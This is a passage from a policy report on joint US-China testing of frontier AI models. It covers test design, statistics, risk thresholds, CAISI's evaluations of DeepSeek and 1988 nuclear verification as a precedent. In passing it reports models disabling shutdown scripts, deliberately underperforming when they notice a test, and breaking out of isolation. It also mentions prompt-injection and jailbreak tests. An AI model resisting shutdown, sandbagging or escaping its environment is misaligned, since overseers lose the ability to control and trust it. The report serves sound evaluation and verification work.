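This seems to conflict with the earlier lesson about small changes. The models may have been too weak for the settings to matter much. A model that can't solve a puzzle with 2.5 million tokens may not solve it with 5 million either, whereas a stronger one might. UK AISI sensibly concludes that testers should try several settings on a handful of tasks for each new model before fixing them for the full test. It would therefore be a mistake for a treaty to set one temperature for all models.

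### What the text has to fix

In February 2026 the network's members published the lessons they agreed on, including that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, that others should be able to repeat it, and that the report should state how uncertain the result is. They did not agree on how much evaluators should share or how flexible a report template should be. In July they completed a fuller guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for tests that software scores automatically. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, adds advice on the report.

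A shared test would have to specify at least the nine items in this table. The examples come from the two guides and the two larger exercises.

| Item | What to write down | How a change alters the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The ability or behaviour tested, and whether best or typical performance counts | A search for the best performance can reveal abilities that everyday use does not |
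| Model version | Exact version, the company hosting it, safeguards on or off | A host that compresses the model may lower its scores |
| Prompts | Exact wording in each language | "Forge" became "copy" in a Malay prompt about handwriting, so the request sounded innocent |
| Tools | What the agent may use, with a check that every task is solvable | A wrong file name in one hacking puzzle made 4 of 10 attempts fail |
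| Attempts | Number per task, and whether one success or the average counts | One model solved 45 of 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others |
| Elicitation effort | Limits on tuning, reasoning and tokens | More reasoning generally raises scores and costs |
| Scoring rule | Definitions of pass and fail, with borderline examples | An agent that starts a harmful task and then pauses to ask a question fails only if partial compliance counts |
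| Judge model | Version, instructions, and the share of answers that people recheck | A judge told to look for the word "backpropagation" missed an answer that described related ideas |
| Report | Settings, errors, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Without a margin of error, 87 out of 100 looks better than 83, though chance could explain the gap |

The row on attempts deserves more attention than it usually gets. If one success in ten counts, the model gets full credit for all 45 of those puzzles. If the average counts, it gets only part. A government worried about a cyberattack would probably want the first rule, since an attacker can try again, while a company choosing a reliable assistant would want the second. (Which score should then count as dangerous is a separate decision.)

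Elicitation is the hardest part of a shared test for rivals to agree on. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but not always produce them in the same way. If a test is meant to measure the best a model can do, identical prompts would make the comparison less fair, because a prompt that suits an American model may understate what a Chinese one can do. But good elicitation methods are also what each side least wants to share, as Bucknall and colleagues pointed out. The agreement could instead give each institute the same staff hours, computing budget and rule for when to stop, and let each use its own methods. Each side would then know how much effort the other had agreed to make, but not whether it had made it.

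If evaluators tune their prompts while watching the final score, that score ends up reflecting how long they kept trying. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping three separate sets of questions: a few for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that no one looks at until the end. It also recommends preregistration as best practice, which means settling the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins. Preregistration matters more between rivals than between friendly countries because it stops either side from choosing the scoring rule after seeing which one favours its model.

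ISED favours openness in test reports by default, but would withhold questions on weapons or hacking, jailbreak methods, and part of any question set that developers might otherwise train on. The evaluator would instead describe how the questions were made and checked, perhaps with invented examples. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, the developer and trusted bodies such as the network's members, which do not include China. A bilateral agreement with China would therefore need another level, with more detail than the public gets but less than an ally gets.

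The July guide from NAAIMES also leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Testing for escape from human control, which looked like the best subject for common testing, requires all three. The network intends to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, the agreed methods are strongest for question-and-answer tests, where the two governments have less to fear.

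### Comparing 12 per cent with 17

Return to the two agencies, and suppose that each used 500 separate prompts. The usual way to judge the gap is to compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.12 and 0.17, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. With 500 prompts each, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is about 2.25 standard errors. If the two models were equally safe, a gap this large would turn up about once in 40 comparisons. By convention, statisticians treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as a sign of a real difference.

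If each agency ran only 200 prompts and got the same two percentages, the standard error would rise to 3.5 points and the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in six. Even 500 prompts each is a bit low, because each agency needs about 775 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 12 and 17 per cent. The multilingual exercise had at most 699 prompts per language, and the fraud strand of the agent exercise had 156.

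Using separate prompts matters because a model tends to answer the same prompt in similar ways. If an agency collected 500 answers by asking 50 prompts ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.5, those answers would give only as much information as about 91 separate prompts. Tuning also uses up prompts. Under NAAIMES's rule of thumb, an agency that began with 500 would have 100 to 150 left for the final score, and the gap would then be only slightly more than one standard error.

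The agencies could compare the models more precisely by giving both the same 500 prompts. Suppose the first model gave 60 unsafe answers and the second gave 85, with 45 prompts drawing an unsafe answer from both. Those 45 don't affect the difference between the scores, which comes from the 15 prompts that only the first model failed and the 40 that only the second failed. The gap of 25 would then be about 3.4 standard errors. Specialists could also read and debate the 55 prompts on which the models differed. However, each side would have to show the other its prompts, which it might do for tax evasion but not for nerve agents.

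All of this assumes that both agencies score correctly. If a judge model makes mistakes, the rate it reports is

reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

where p is the true share of unsafe answers, m is the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Now let both models have a true rate of 17 per cent. One agency scores perfectly. The other uses a lenient judge that misses three unsafe answers in ten and never flags a safe one. It will report 0.17 × 0.7, or about 12 per cent, and the whole gap comes from the judge. This judge would disagree with people on only about 5 per cent of all answers, roughly half the rate that Vij and colleagues found in Mandarin.

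A strict judge can produce the same gap by flagging safe answers. If 12 per cent of each model's answers are unsafe and one agency's judge also wrongly flags 6 per cent of the safe ones, that agency will report a rate of about 17 per cent.

Translation errors usually do less damage alone, but they compound the judge's errors. Suppose one agency's translators soften a tenth of the prompts, as in the Malay example, and the model answers those harmlessly. A true rate of 17 per cent becomes 15.3. If the judge then misses two unsafe answers in ten, the agency reports about 12 per cent, and neither mistake would be obvious to the people making it.

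Using more prompts does not correct errors of this kind. With 10,000 prompts each, the gap would be about ten standard errors, and both governments would be very confident of something false. Having people check the judge's scores helps, but a small check is not enough. In a random sample of 100 answers, only about 17 would be unsafe, and a judge's miss rate estimated from 17 answers could easily be off by 20 percentage points. With a test of 500 answers, the agencies should probably have people score them all.

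People in two countries may still score differently, as the password example showed. The agencies could check for this by exchanging a few hundred answers and scoring them without seeing each other's verdicts. They could also both run the full test on the same published model, using identical weights and prompts. If one agency found 12 per cent and the other 17, they would know that most of the gap came from their methods and could look for the cause before running tests whose results mattered.

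### What a rival would ask for

China could in principle ask to join the network's next exercise, but the United States would have to want it there, and the American position is not encouraging. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that one aim of American participation is to "counter authoritarian influence". The way the exercises work is also an obstacle, though a less political one.

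Adan and colleagues classified what each member did in all three exercises. They found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members often worked on the output of those tools. Kenya, for instance, scored and analysed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. In the agent exercise it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring framework. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

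A lack of money does not seem to explain this, since there is no record of Canada running one either. Adan and colleagues caution that a published report may leave out some of what a member did, and that Canada or Kenya may have been happy to specialise. Dividing the work also has advantages, since a single team running every language on one platform removes many of the differences that spoil a comparison.

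Between allies, this arrangement may raise only a fair complaint about who gets to decide, but a rival would see it as a reason not to take part. A Chinese institute that received a spreadsheet of answers from a foreign platform could check the scoring, but it could not tell whether the answers came from the stated model, whether someone had dropped the awkward ones, or how the model would have answered a different prompt. An American institute asked to score answers from a platform in Shanghai would have the same doubts. Each would be endorsing a result it could not reproduce.

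Adan and colleagues propose conditions for fairer exercises. They had the network's smaller members in mind, but most of the conditions suit rivals even better. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. Each would have direct access to the models, could publish separately, and could keep using the shared questions and tools afterwards. The network would also check judge models in every language.

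This suggests that the United States and China should each run the whole of one written test, instead of both contributing to a single run. Two runs cost more and introduce differences in hosting and software that a single platform avoids, so the trial on a shared published model should come first. Each side could also misreport a run on its own closed model, which careful drafting cannot prevent. A first trial could avoid that problem by using one American and one Chinese model with published weights, with each institute testing both models in English and Mandarin. One side might lead on fraud and the other on privacy, and each would need to share only its prompts and scores beyond what is already public.

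## Agreeing on what counts as a dangerous result

Two institutes can run the same test on the same model, get the same score and still disagree about what to do. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, one government may want to delay its release while the other sees a useful product. An agreement on testing therefore also needs thresholds, which are test results or capability levels at which a developer or state must take a stated action.

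Some thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a nerve agent. Others concern the harm likely to follow, such as the chance that someone will use the model to kill a large number of people within a year. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a developer can start from the level of harm it will tolerate and work back to a limit on capability. In its simplest form the calculation is:

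yearly risk ≈ N × a × s

Here N is the number of groups that would attempt an attack, a is the share of them that could use the model without working safeguards, and s is the chance that a group with such access succeeds. In an invented example, 20 groups would try, and a government accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the model runs only on a company's servers and 5 per cent of the groups get past the safeguards, one group has access, and that group's chance of success can be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the company publishes the weights and all 20 groups have access, each group's chance of success can be no higher than 1 in 20,000.

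Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on N, because estimates of it come from their intelligence services. They could skip the calculation and negotiate a capability threshold directly, but each would still have to make assumptions about attackers and safeguards.

### How each side grades danger

Some of the groundwork exists. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety, and 27 countries and the EU signed a related statement, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts. China did not sign the statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, joined the developers' commitments. Companies and several public bodies have since written their own thresholds.

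The EU's version is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, built a sample company policy around the same four risks, and issued an earlier version in Chinese, English and French. The chapter requires developers to set measurable risk tiers in advance, so that they cannot relax them just before a release. But as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore get the same result, make opposite decisions and both comply.

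China's main official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It replaced version 2.0 in September and grades risk by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A test score bears mainly on intelligence, so the same model could get one grade in a hospital and another in a video game. The framework is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What *AI Safety Governance Framework* 3.0 focuses on"), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks.

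Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, have a framework that looks much more like the Western ones. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings, an idea from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, but once it crosses that line, the developer has to test it more rigorously and add safeguards.

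*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) adapts this system to models with published weights. Developers can release green-zone models, must restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and must suspend the release of red-zone models. An open model should reach the yellow and red zones at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a skilled team can strip out its safeguards and repost it for anyone to download. Testers therefore have to measure what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, says it staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in August, letting selected security partners test it first and publishing the weights only after its safety evaluations.

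The United States has not published its own danger scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, says there is "no common measuring stick" and that developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It would have NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies set official hazard levels within six months. For now, the government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent of the tasks in the Cybench hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. It compared the models but did not say what score would be dangerous.

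### The crosswalk

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that a way to map risks from one framework to another is an important foundation for governing those risks. The table maps three severe harms across frameworks, using the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to represent the American developers.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of human control |
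|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Makes attacks much easier or much worse; developer sets the tier | The same, for large-scale attacks; developer sets the tier | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model; developer sets the tier |
| TC260 | Version 2.0: terrorists could learn to make weapons | Attackers need less skill; agents may attack on their own | Model refuses shutdown, hides its abilities or breaks out of a test |
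| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Red and yellow lines, lower for open models | Red and yellow lines, lower for open models | Red and yellow lines; no good evidence that open release adds risk |
| US government | No published level | Scores, but no published level | No published level |
| OpenAI | Gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Closest match: speeds up AI research as much as a skilled engineer assisting every researcher |
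| What matches | Concern about help for people without expertise | Concern about automation and lower skill | Behaviours such as deception and resisting shutdown |
| What is undefined | How much help is too much | Which targets count, and how much human help the model may have | How often a behaviour must occur, and under what test conditions |

The frameworks agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of the TC260 framework contained perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models learn information useful for weapons during training. Among other remedies, it proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences for open models, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

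The two sides would have to agree on what a model's "help" is compared with. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, a phrase quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Tse and colleagues similarly treat the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. Comparing a model with whatever is already available makes sense for one developer, but it would work badly between rivals. Once a Chinese laboratory had released a dangerous model, an American one could release an equally dangerous model and argue that it added nothing, and the next Chinese release could then go slightly further. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up over successive releases. OpenAI avoids this problem by always comparing its models with the tools of 2021, and a treaty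 should probably fix a date too.

The two sides use similar wording on cyberattacks but have different worries. TC260 lists criminals and runaway agents, but it also worries that uneven AI development will upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. By that reasoning, the American lead is itself a safety risk. The United States would not accept a threshold that treated its lead as a risk, so a common text would have to refer to attacks by criminals or by agents acting without orders.

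Thresholds for loss of control are harder to agree on because they are the vaguest in the table. Both sides recognise the same behaviours. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested models for strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, cyberattacks and persuasion in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). But a model that resists shutdown in 2 per cent of trials may be more worrying than one that resists in 10 per cent, if the second model faced an artificial test designed to provoke resistance.

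A list of events may work better than a score for this risk. The two governments could agree, for example, that a developer must report any case in which a model leaves its test environment or disables its monitoring without instructions. Testers would not have to agree on how dangerous the model was in general. The reports could go through the incident channel.

The action a threshold triggers matters as much as where the threshold is set. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives milder options than a ban on release, including telling a regulator or running deeper evaluations with outside testers. The United States and China could agree on a yellow line that, when crossed, would require only more testing and a notice to the other side. Each government would still decide when to stop a release. This would be a weak rule, but it would let both sides see whether their thresholds worked before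 any major decisions depended on them.

They would also need to revise the thresholds often. TC260 has issued three versions of its framework in three years. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own since May 2024, and the latest merged its categories for misalignment and automated AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If a treaty simply cited these documents, its meaning could change whenever a company or committee edited them. The thresholds should therefore be in an annex that specialists can update by joint agreement.

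### What "safety" includes in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for a wider range of problems than American or European testers usually mean by "safety". TC260's Framework 3.0 lists a model's output of illegal information as a safety risk, along with the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American negotiator who agreed to discuss "AI safety" in this sense would also be agreeing to discuss American chip policy.

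The difference is clearest in GB/T 45654-2025, China's national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document from TC260 that set out the tests in detail. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, threats to national unity and damage to the country's image. It also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

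Under the 2024 document, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to talk about China.

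This test's 90 per cent pass rate is a reasonable way to measure how reliably a service follows content rules, but it would be a terrible threshold for weapons. If testers spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32, and a model could fail every question on three of them and still pass. One complete answer about a nerve agent matters more than dozens of rude ones, so severe harms need their own test and their own limit.

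A Chinese certificate of compliance would therefore be of little use to an American regulator, because it combines dangers that both governments recognise with political rules that only China accepts. If Chinese testers reported the results separately for each risk, the Americans could use some of them.

### How Americans test Chinese models

American testing is also partly political. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for federal evaluations of foreign AI systems. CAISI began with the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing its models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

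Two of the tests concerned security. In one, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material an agent had to work with. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In the other, a jailbreaking test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models, CADE reports.

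A third test measured how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in several languages and compared each answer with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. An answer that agreed with two of the ten points on a list would score 20 per cent, and CAISI averaged the scores. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

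Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later scored about 7 per cent in English and 26 per cent in Chinese. CAISI had expanded its list of questions and talking points since testing DeepSeek V3.1 and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly, so they do not show that Kimi repeats the party line more often. An older DeepSeek model tested in the same round as Kimi scored about as high in Chinese.

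The measure has other weaknesses. CAISI presents the results as a measure of censorship, but a flat refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would seem to score zero, since it repeats no talking point. The measure also covers only one government's narratives. A Chinese institute could write a list of Washington's talking points and would probably find that American models repeat more of them than Chinese models do. The two lists would not be equally accurate, but no joint body of American and Chinese officials could rule on which was more accurate.

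The security results are more useful, though the comparison may be partly unfair. A closed American model can run behind its developer's filters, while a tester who downloads an open model gets only the protection built into the weights. That difference matters to a company choosing a model, but it does not show which laboratory trained its model better. TC260 also notes that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards.

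The way CAISI's work is presented also makes it hard for China to accept. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called the DeepSeek study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Chinese officials had objected to this kind of language before the study. When several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, the foreign ministry accused them of overstretching national security and politicising technology, an objection that does not address the 94 per cent result.

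CAISI's later work on DeepSeek V4 is a better template for a joint test. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and first reproduced the company's own score on a set of science questions, to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's scores. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the American ones. DeepSeek could dispute that estimate by pointing to a particular setting or benchmark, which is a much easier argument to settle than one about talking points.

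### Leaving political content to each state

One solution is to limit the common test to physical and cyber harms and let each state judge political content by its own rules. CAISI could still test models for talking points, and China could still use its question bank, but the joint result would include neither.

This has support on both sides. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin met in London and signed a statement on the shared threats of AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could have some of a state's hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society"). The hazard levels in the American proposal would also cover weapons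 of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with no political category.

Some Americans will object that a joint test would make censored models look respectable, especially if Chinese companies advertised a good result abroad. Stating clearly what the test leaves out would reduce that problem, and CAISI could publish its political findings separately on the same day. China might dislike that, but it would be no worse off than it is now.

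Persuasion is a more serious difficulty, because it can cause physical harm through political speech. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, and the Shanghai framework has a red line for it. Google DeepMind added a capability level for it in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*). But OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks that year, and the American proposal leaves it out.

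Suppose a chemical plant leaks near a large city, and the authorities tell people to stay indoors. A user asks a model for 10,000 personalised messages saying that the order is a lie and that everyone should go outside. Both governments would want the model to refuse, because people who believed the messages could die.

Now suppose the user claims that officials are hiding the size of the leak and wants messages urging residents to leave. The model cannot check the claim. The messages could save lives if it is true, but could send thousands of people into a toxic cloud if it is false. A Chinese evaluator might require a refusal because the standard covers false information and social stability, while an American evaluator might count the same refusal as censorship. Both could sincerely say that they were judging physical safety.

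Testers could avoid that dispute by measuring how persuasive a model is on a neutral, made-up subject. They might ask volunteers to rate the safety of a fictional building material, let them talk to the model, and then ask again. But the result would not show whether the model would write the messages about the leak, and a useful threshold would be hard to set. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports the Shanghai laboratory's first round of tests, found that no model crossed a red line but most were already in the yellow zone for persuasion. If entering the yellow zone triggered extra testing, nearly every new model would need it.

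A first US-China agreement should therefore leave persuasion out, or at most have the two sides exchange results without requiring either to act on them. The EU would find this harder to accept because of its own code. For other borderline cases, negotiators could ask whether they can define the harm without deciding if a government is telling the truth. They can define it for instructions to poison a reservoir, but not for a message accusing officials of covering up a poisoning.

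## Testing a rival's model without exposing secrets

Once two governments have agreed on a threshold, each still has to decide whether to believe the other's results. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on ways to check each other.

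### The Joint Verification Experiment

The experiment concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty was not ratified until 1990, but both countries said they were keeping to the limit. Negotiators had expected each side to check the other mainly with seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces how this reliance on seismometers led to years of American accusations that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit, largely because of a mistake about geology.

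A seismologist measures the size of the waves from an explosion and converts it into a yield with a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the local rock

American scientists had worked out A and B from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock far below the surface absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The Americans had known about this effect since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. But in 1977 an Air Force review panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear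 Tests*, also blamed the incorrect claims of cheating on failing to allow for geology.

The readings also varied by chance. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that such remote measurement was too inaccurate to verify the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheat could not rely on the error being in its favour. A 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of looking legal, and the same chance of looking like 600 kilotons or more. Seismologists could also have reduced the error by combining several kinds of wave. With n independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

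The Reagan administration preferred an American method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3, although an error of one metre in the distance can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also cannot measure secret tests, because someone has to drill the hole and install the cable beforehand.

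The result in Nevada was awkward for the Americans because CORRTEX measured their own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismologists using the supposedly unreliable remote method got 140. The Soviet news agency TASS welcomed the result. But the American readings were not evidence of a violation, because they were within the method's stated margin of error, and a state that tests right up to a limit will sometimes get a reading above it.

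The experiment let both sides calibrate their instruments against an explosion at each site. They then included both methods in the treaty's verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits ratification to the experiment's success, which is probably too simple. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits on testing was political, and that some American officials liked CORRTEX because arguing about it would delay a complete ban. The experiment answered a technical objection, which helped once both governments were willing to ratify.

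Calibration is the part most useful to AI testers, who could use a shared published model as their reference. Much of the rest of the analogy fails. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, whereas an explosion has a single yield. Outsiders can detect the shaking from an explosion far beyond the host's borders, but a model can run in a data centre without giving them any sign of what it can do. AI testers usually have to put their questions into a machine that someone else controls, while the visiting scientists in 1988 brought their own instruments. A developer can also alter a model an hour after the test.

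The limit on the size of nuclear tests also required little sacrifice. Before it took effect in 1976, the Americans tested the larger warheads they wanted and assumed the Soviets had done the same. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy with AI "methodological, not strategic". If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

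### Four forms of access

The table ranks the main forms of access, starting with the one that gives the strongest evidence.

| Access | What the tester learns about the model | What the developer learns about the test | What a result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Everything in the file | Nothing, if the tester uses its own computers | What that file can do, even after retraining |
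| Sealed computing | Only what both agreed to release, such as a score | Only what both agreed to release | That a particular file produced the result, if the hardware is sound |
| Supervised visit | Its answers, plus whatever visitors notice about the site, staff and security | The questions, unless visitors bring protected equipment | That a machine at the site gave those answers |
| Public interface | Its answers | The questions | That the service gave those answers that day |

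A rival's model is easiest to test when its weights are published, as the American tests of Chinese open models showed. Testing through the public interface is the weakest option because the developer can read the questions and could send the tester's requests to a specially prepared model. A contract can forbid both, but a rival would have to trust the developer to honour it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights solely so that it could keep its questions secret.

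A supervised visit is closest to what happened in 1988. Visitors can watch the test and question the staff, but they cannot tell which model is running just by watching the computer. Sealed computing could ease the usual trade-off between transparency and security, because it would prove more than a visit while revealing less.

### How a sealed test works

A sealed test depends on a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code or to reconstruct a file from its code. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights to identify the model while keeping the weights secret.

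The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran on which data. Each chip derives its signing key from a secret that the manufacturer builds into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

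The steps below combine designs from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), and Trask and colleagues.

1. The developer and the tester agree on the test program, the scoring rule and who will see the result.
2. The developer publishes the hash of the model's weights.
3. The tester publishes the hash of the hidden questions, after adding a long random number so that nobody can identify a question by guessing.
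4. One side starts an enclave on a machine with protected chips. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
5. Each side sends the enclave a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and hashes of the software it has loaded. Each side checks those hashes against the software it approved, and the number shows that the report is new.
6. Both sides send their files through encrypted channels that end inside the enclave. The program hashes the files and stops if they do not match the published hashes.
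7. The model answers the questions, the enclave signs the result and shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

The signed result has roughly this form:

Sign[h(W), h(Q), h(C), R, n]

Here h is the hash function, W the weights, Q the questions, C the test program, R the result and n the new random number. Changing even one digit of the score would invalidate the signature.

The developer may worry that the hidden questions are unfair. If the tester hashed each question separately before hashing the whole set, it can later reveal a few and prove that they were in the test. If 10 per cent of 500 questions were improper, a developer that inspected 30 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the tester could not reuse those 30.

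Secret program code is harder to handle because a developer may want to hide the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data outside.

The two sides also have to decide whether the model's answers may leave the enclave. If the answers leave, people can score them, but the tester also receives any dangerous instructions the model wrote. If only a score leaves, a judge model has to score the answers inside the enclave, and judge models made many mistakes in the joint exercises. Releasing the answers seems better for fraud tests. For weapons tests, the two sides may have to accept a less accurate score or use questions with short answers that software can mark reliably.

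### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this to AI. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. When a user asks the model a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights.

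A rival's model can be tested without exposing its secrets because software can turn the model's calculations into equations. These hold for every value of a variable if the calculations are correct, but for very few values if they are wrong. Checking one random value from an enormous range will therefore almost certainly expose an error. Further cryptography hides the numbers in the equations.

Wang used this shortcut on a multiplication in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Multiplying the two tables of numbers, one 24 by 7,168 and the other 7,168 by 512, takes about 88 million small multiplications. The shortcut reduces the proof problem to roughly 3.8 million steps. Producing the proof still took 57 hours on a powerful workstation, but checking it took about a third of a second.

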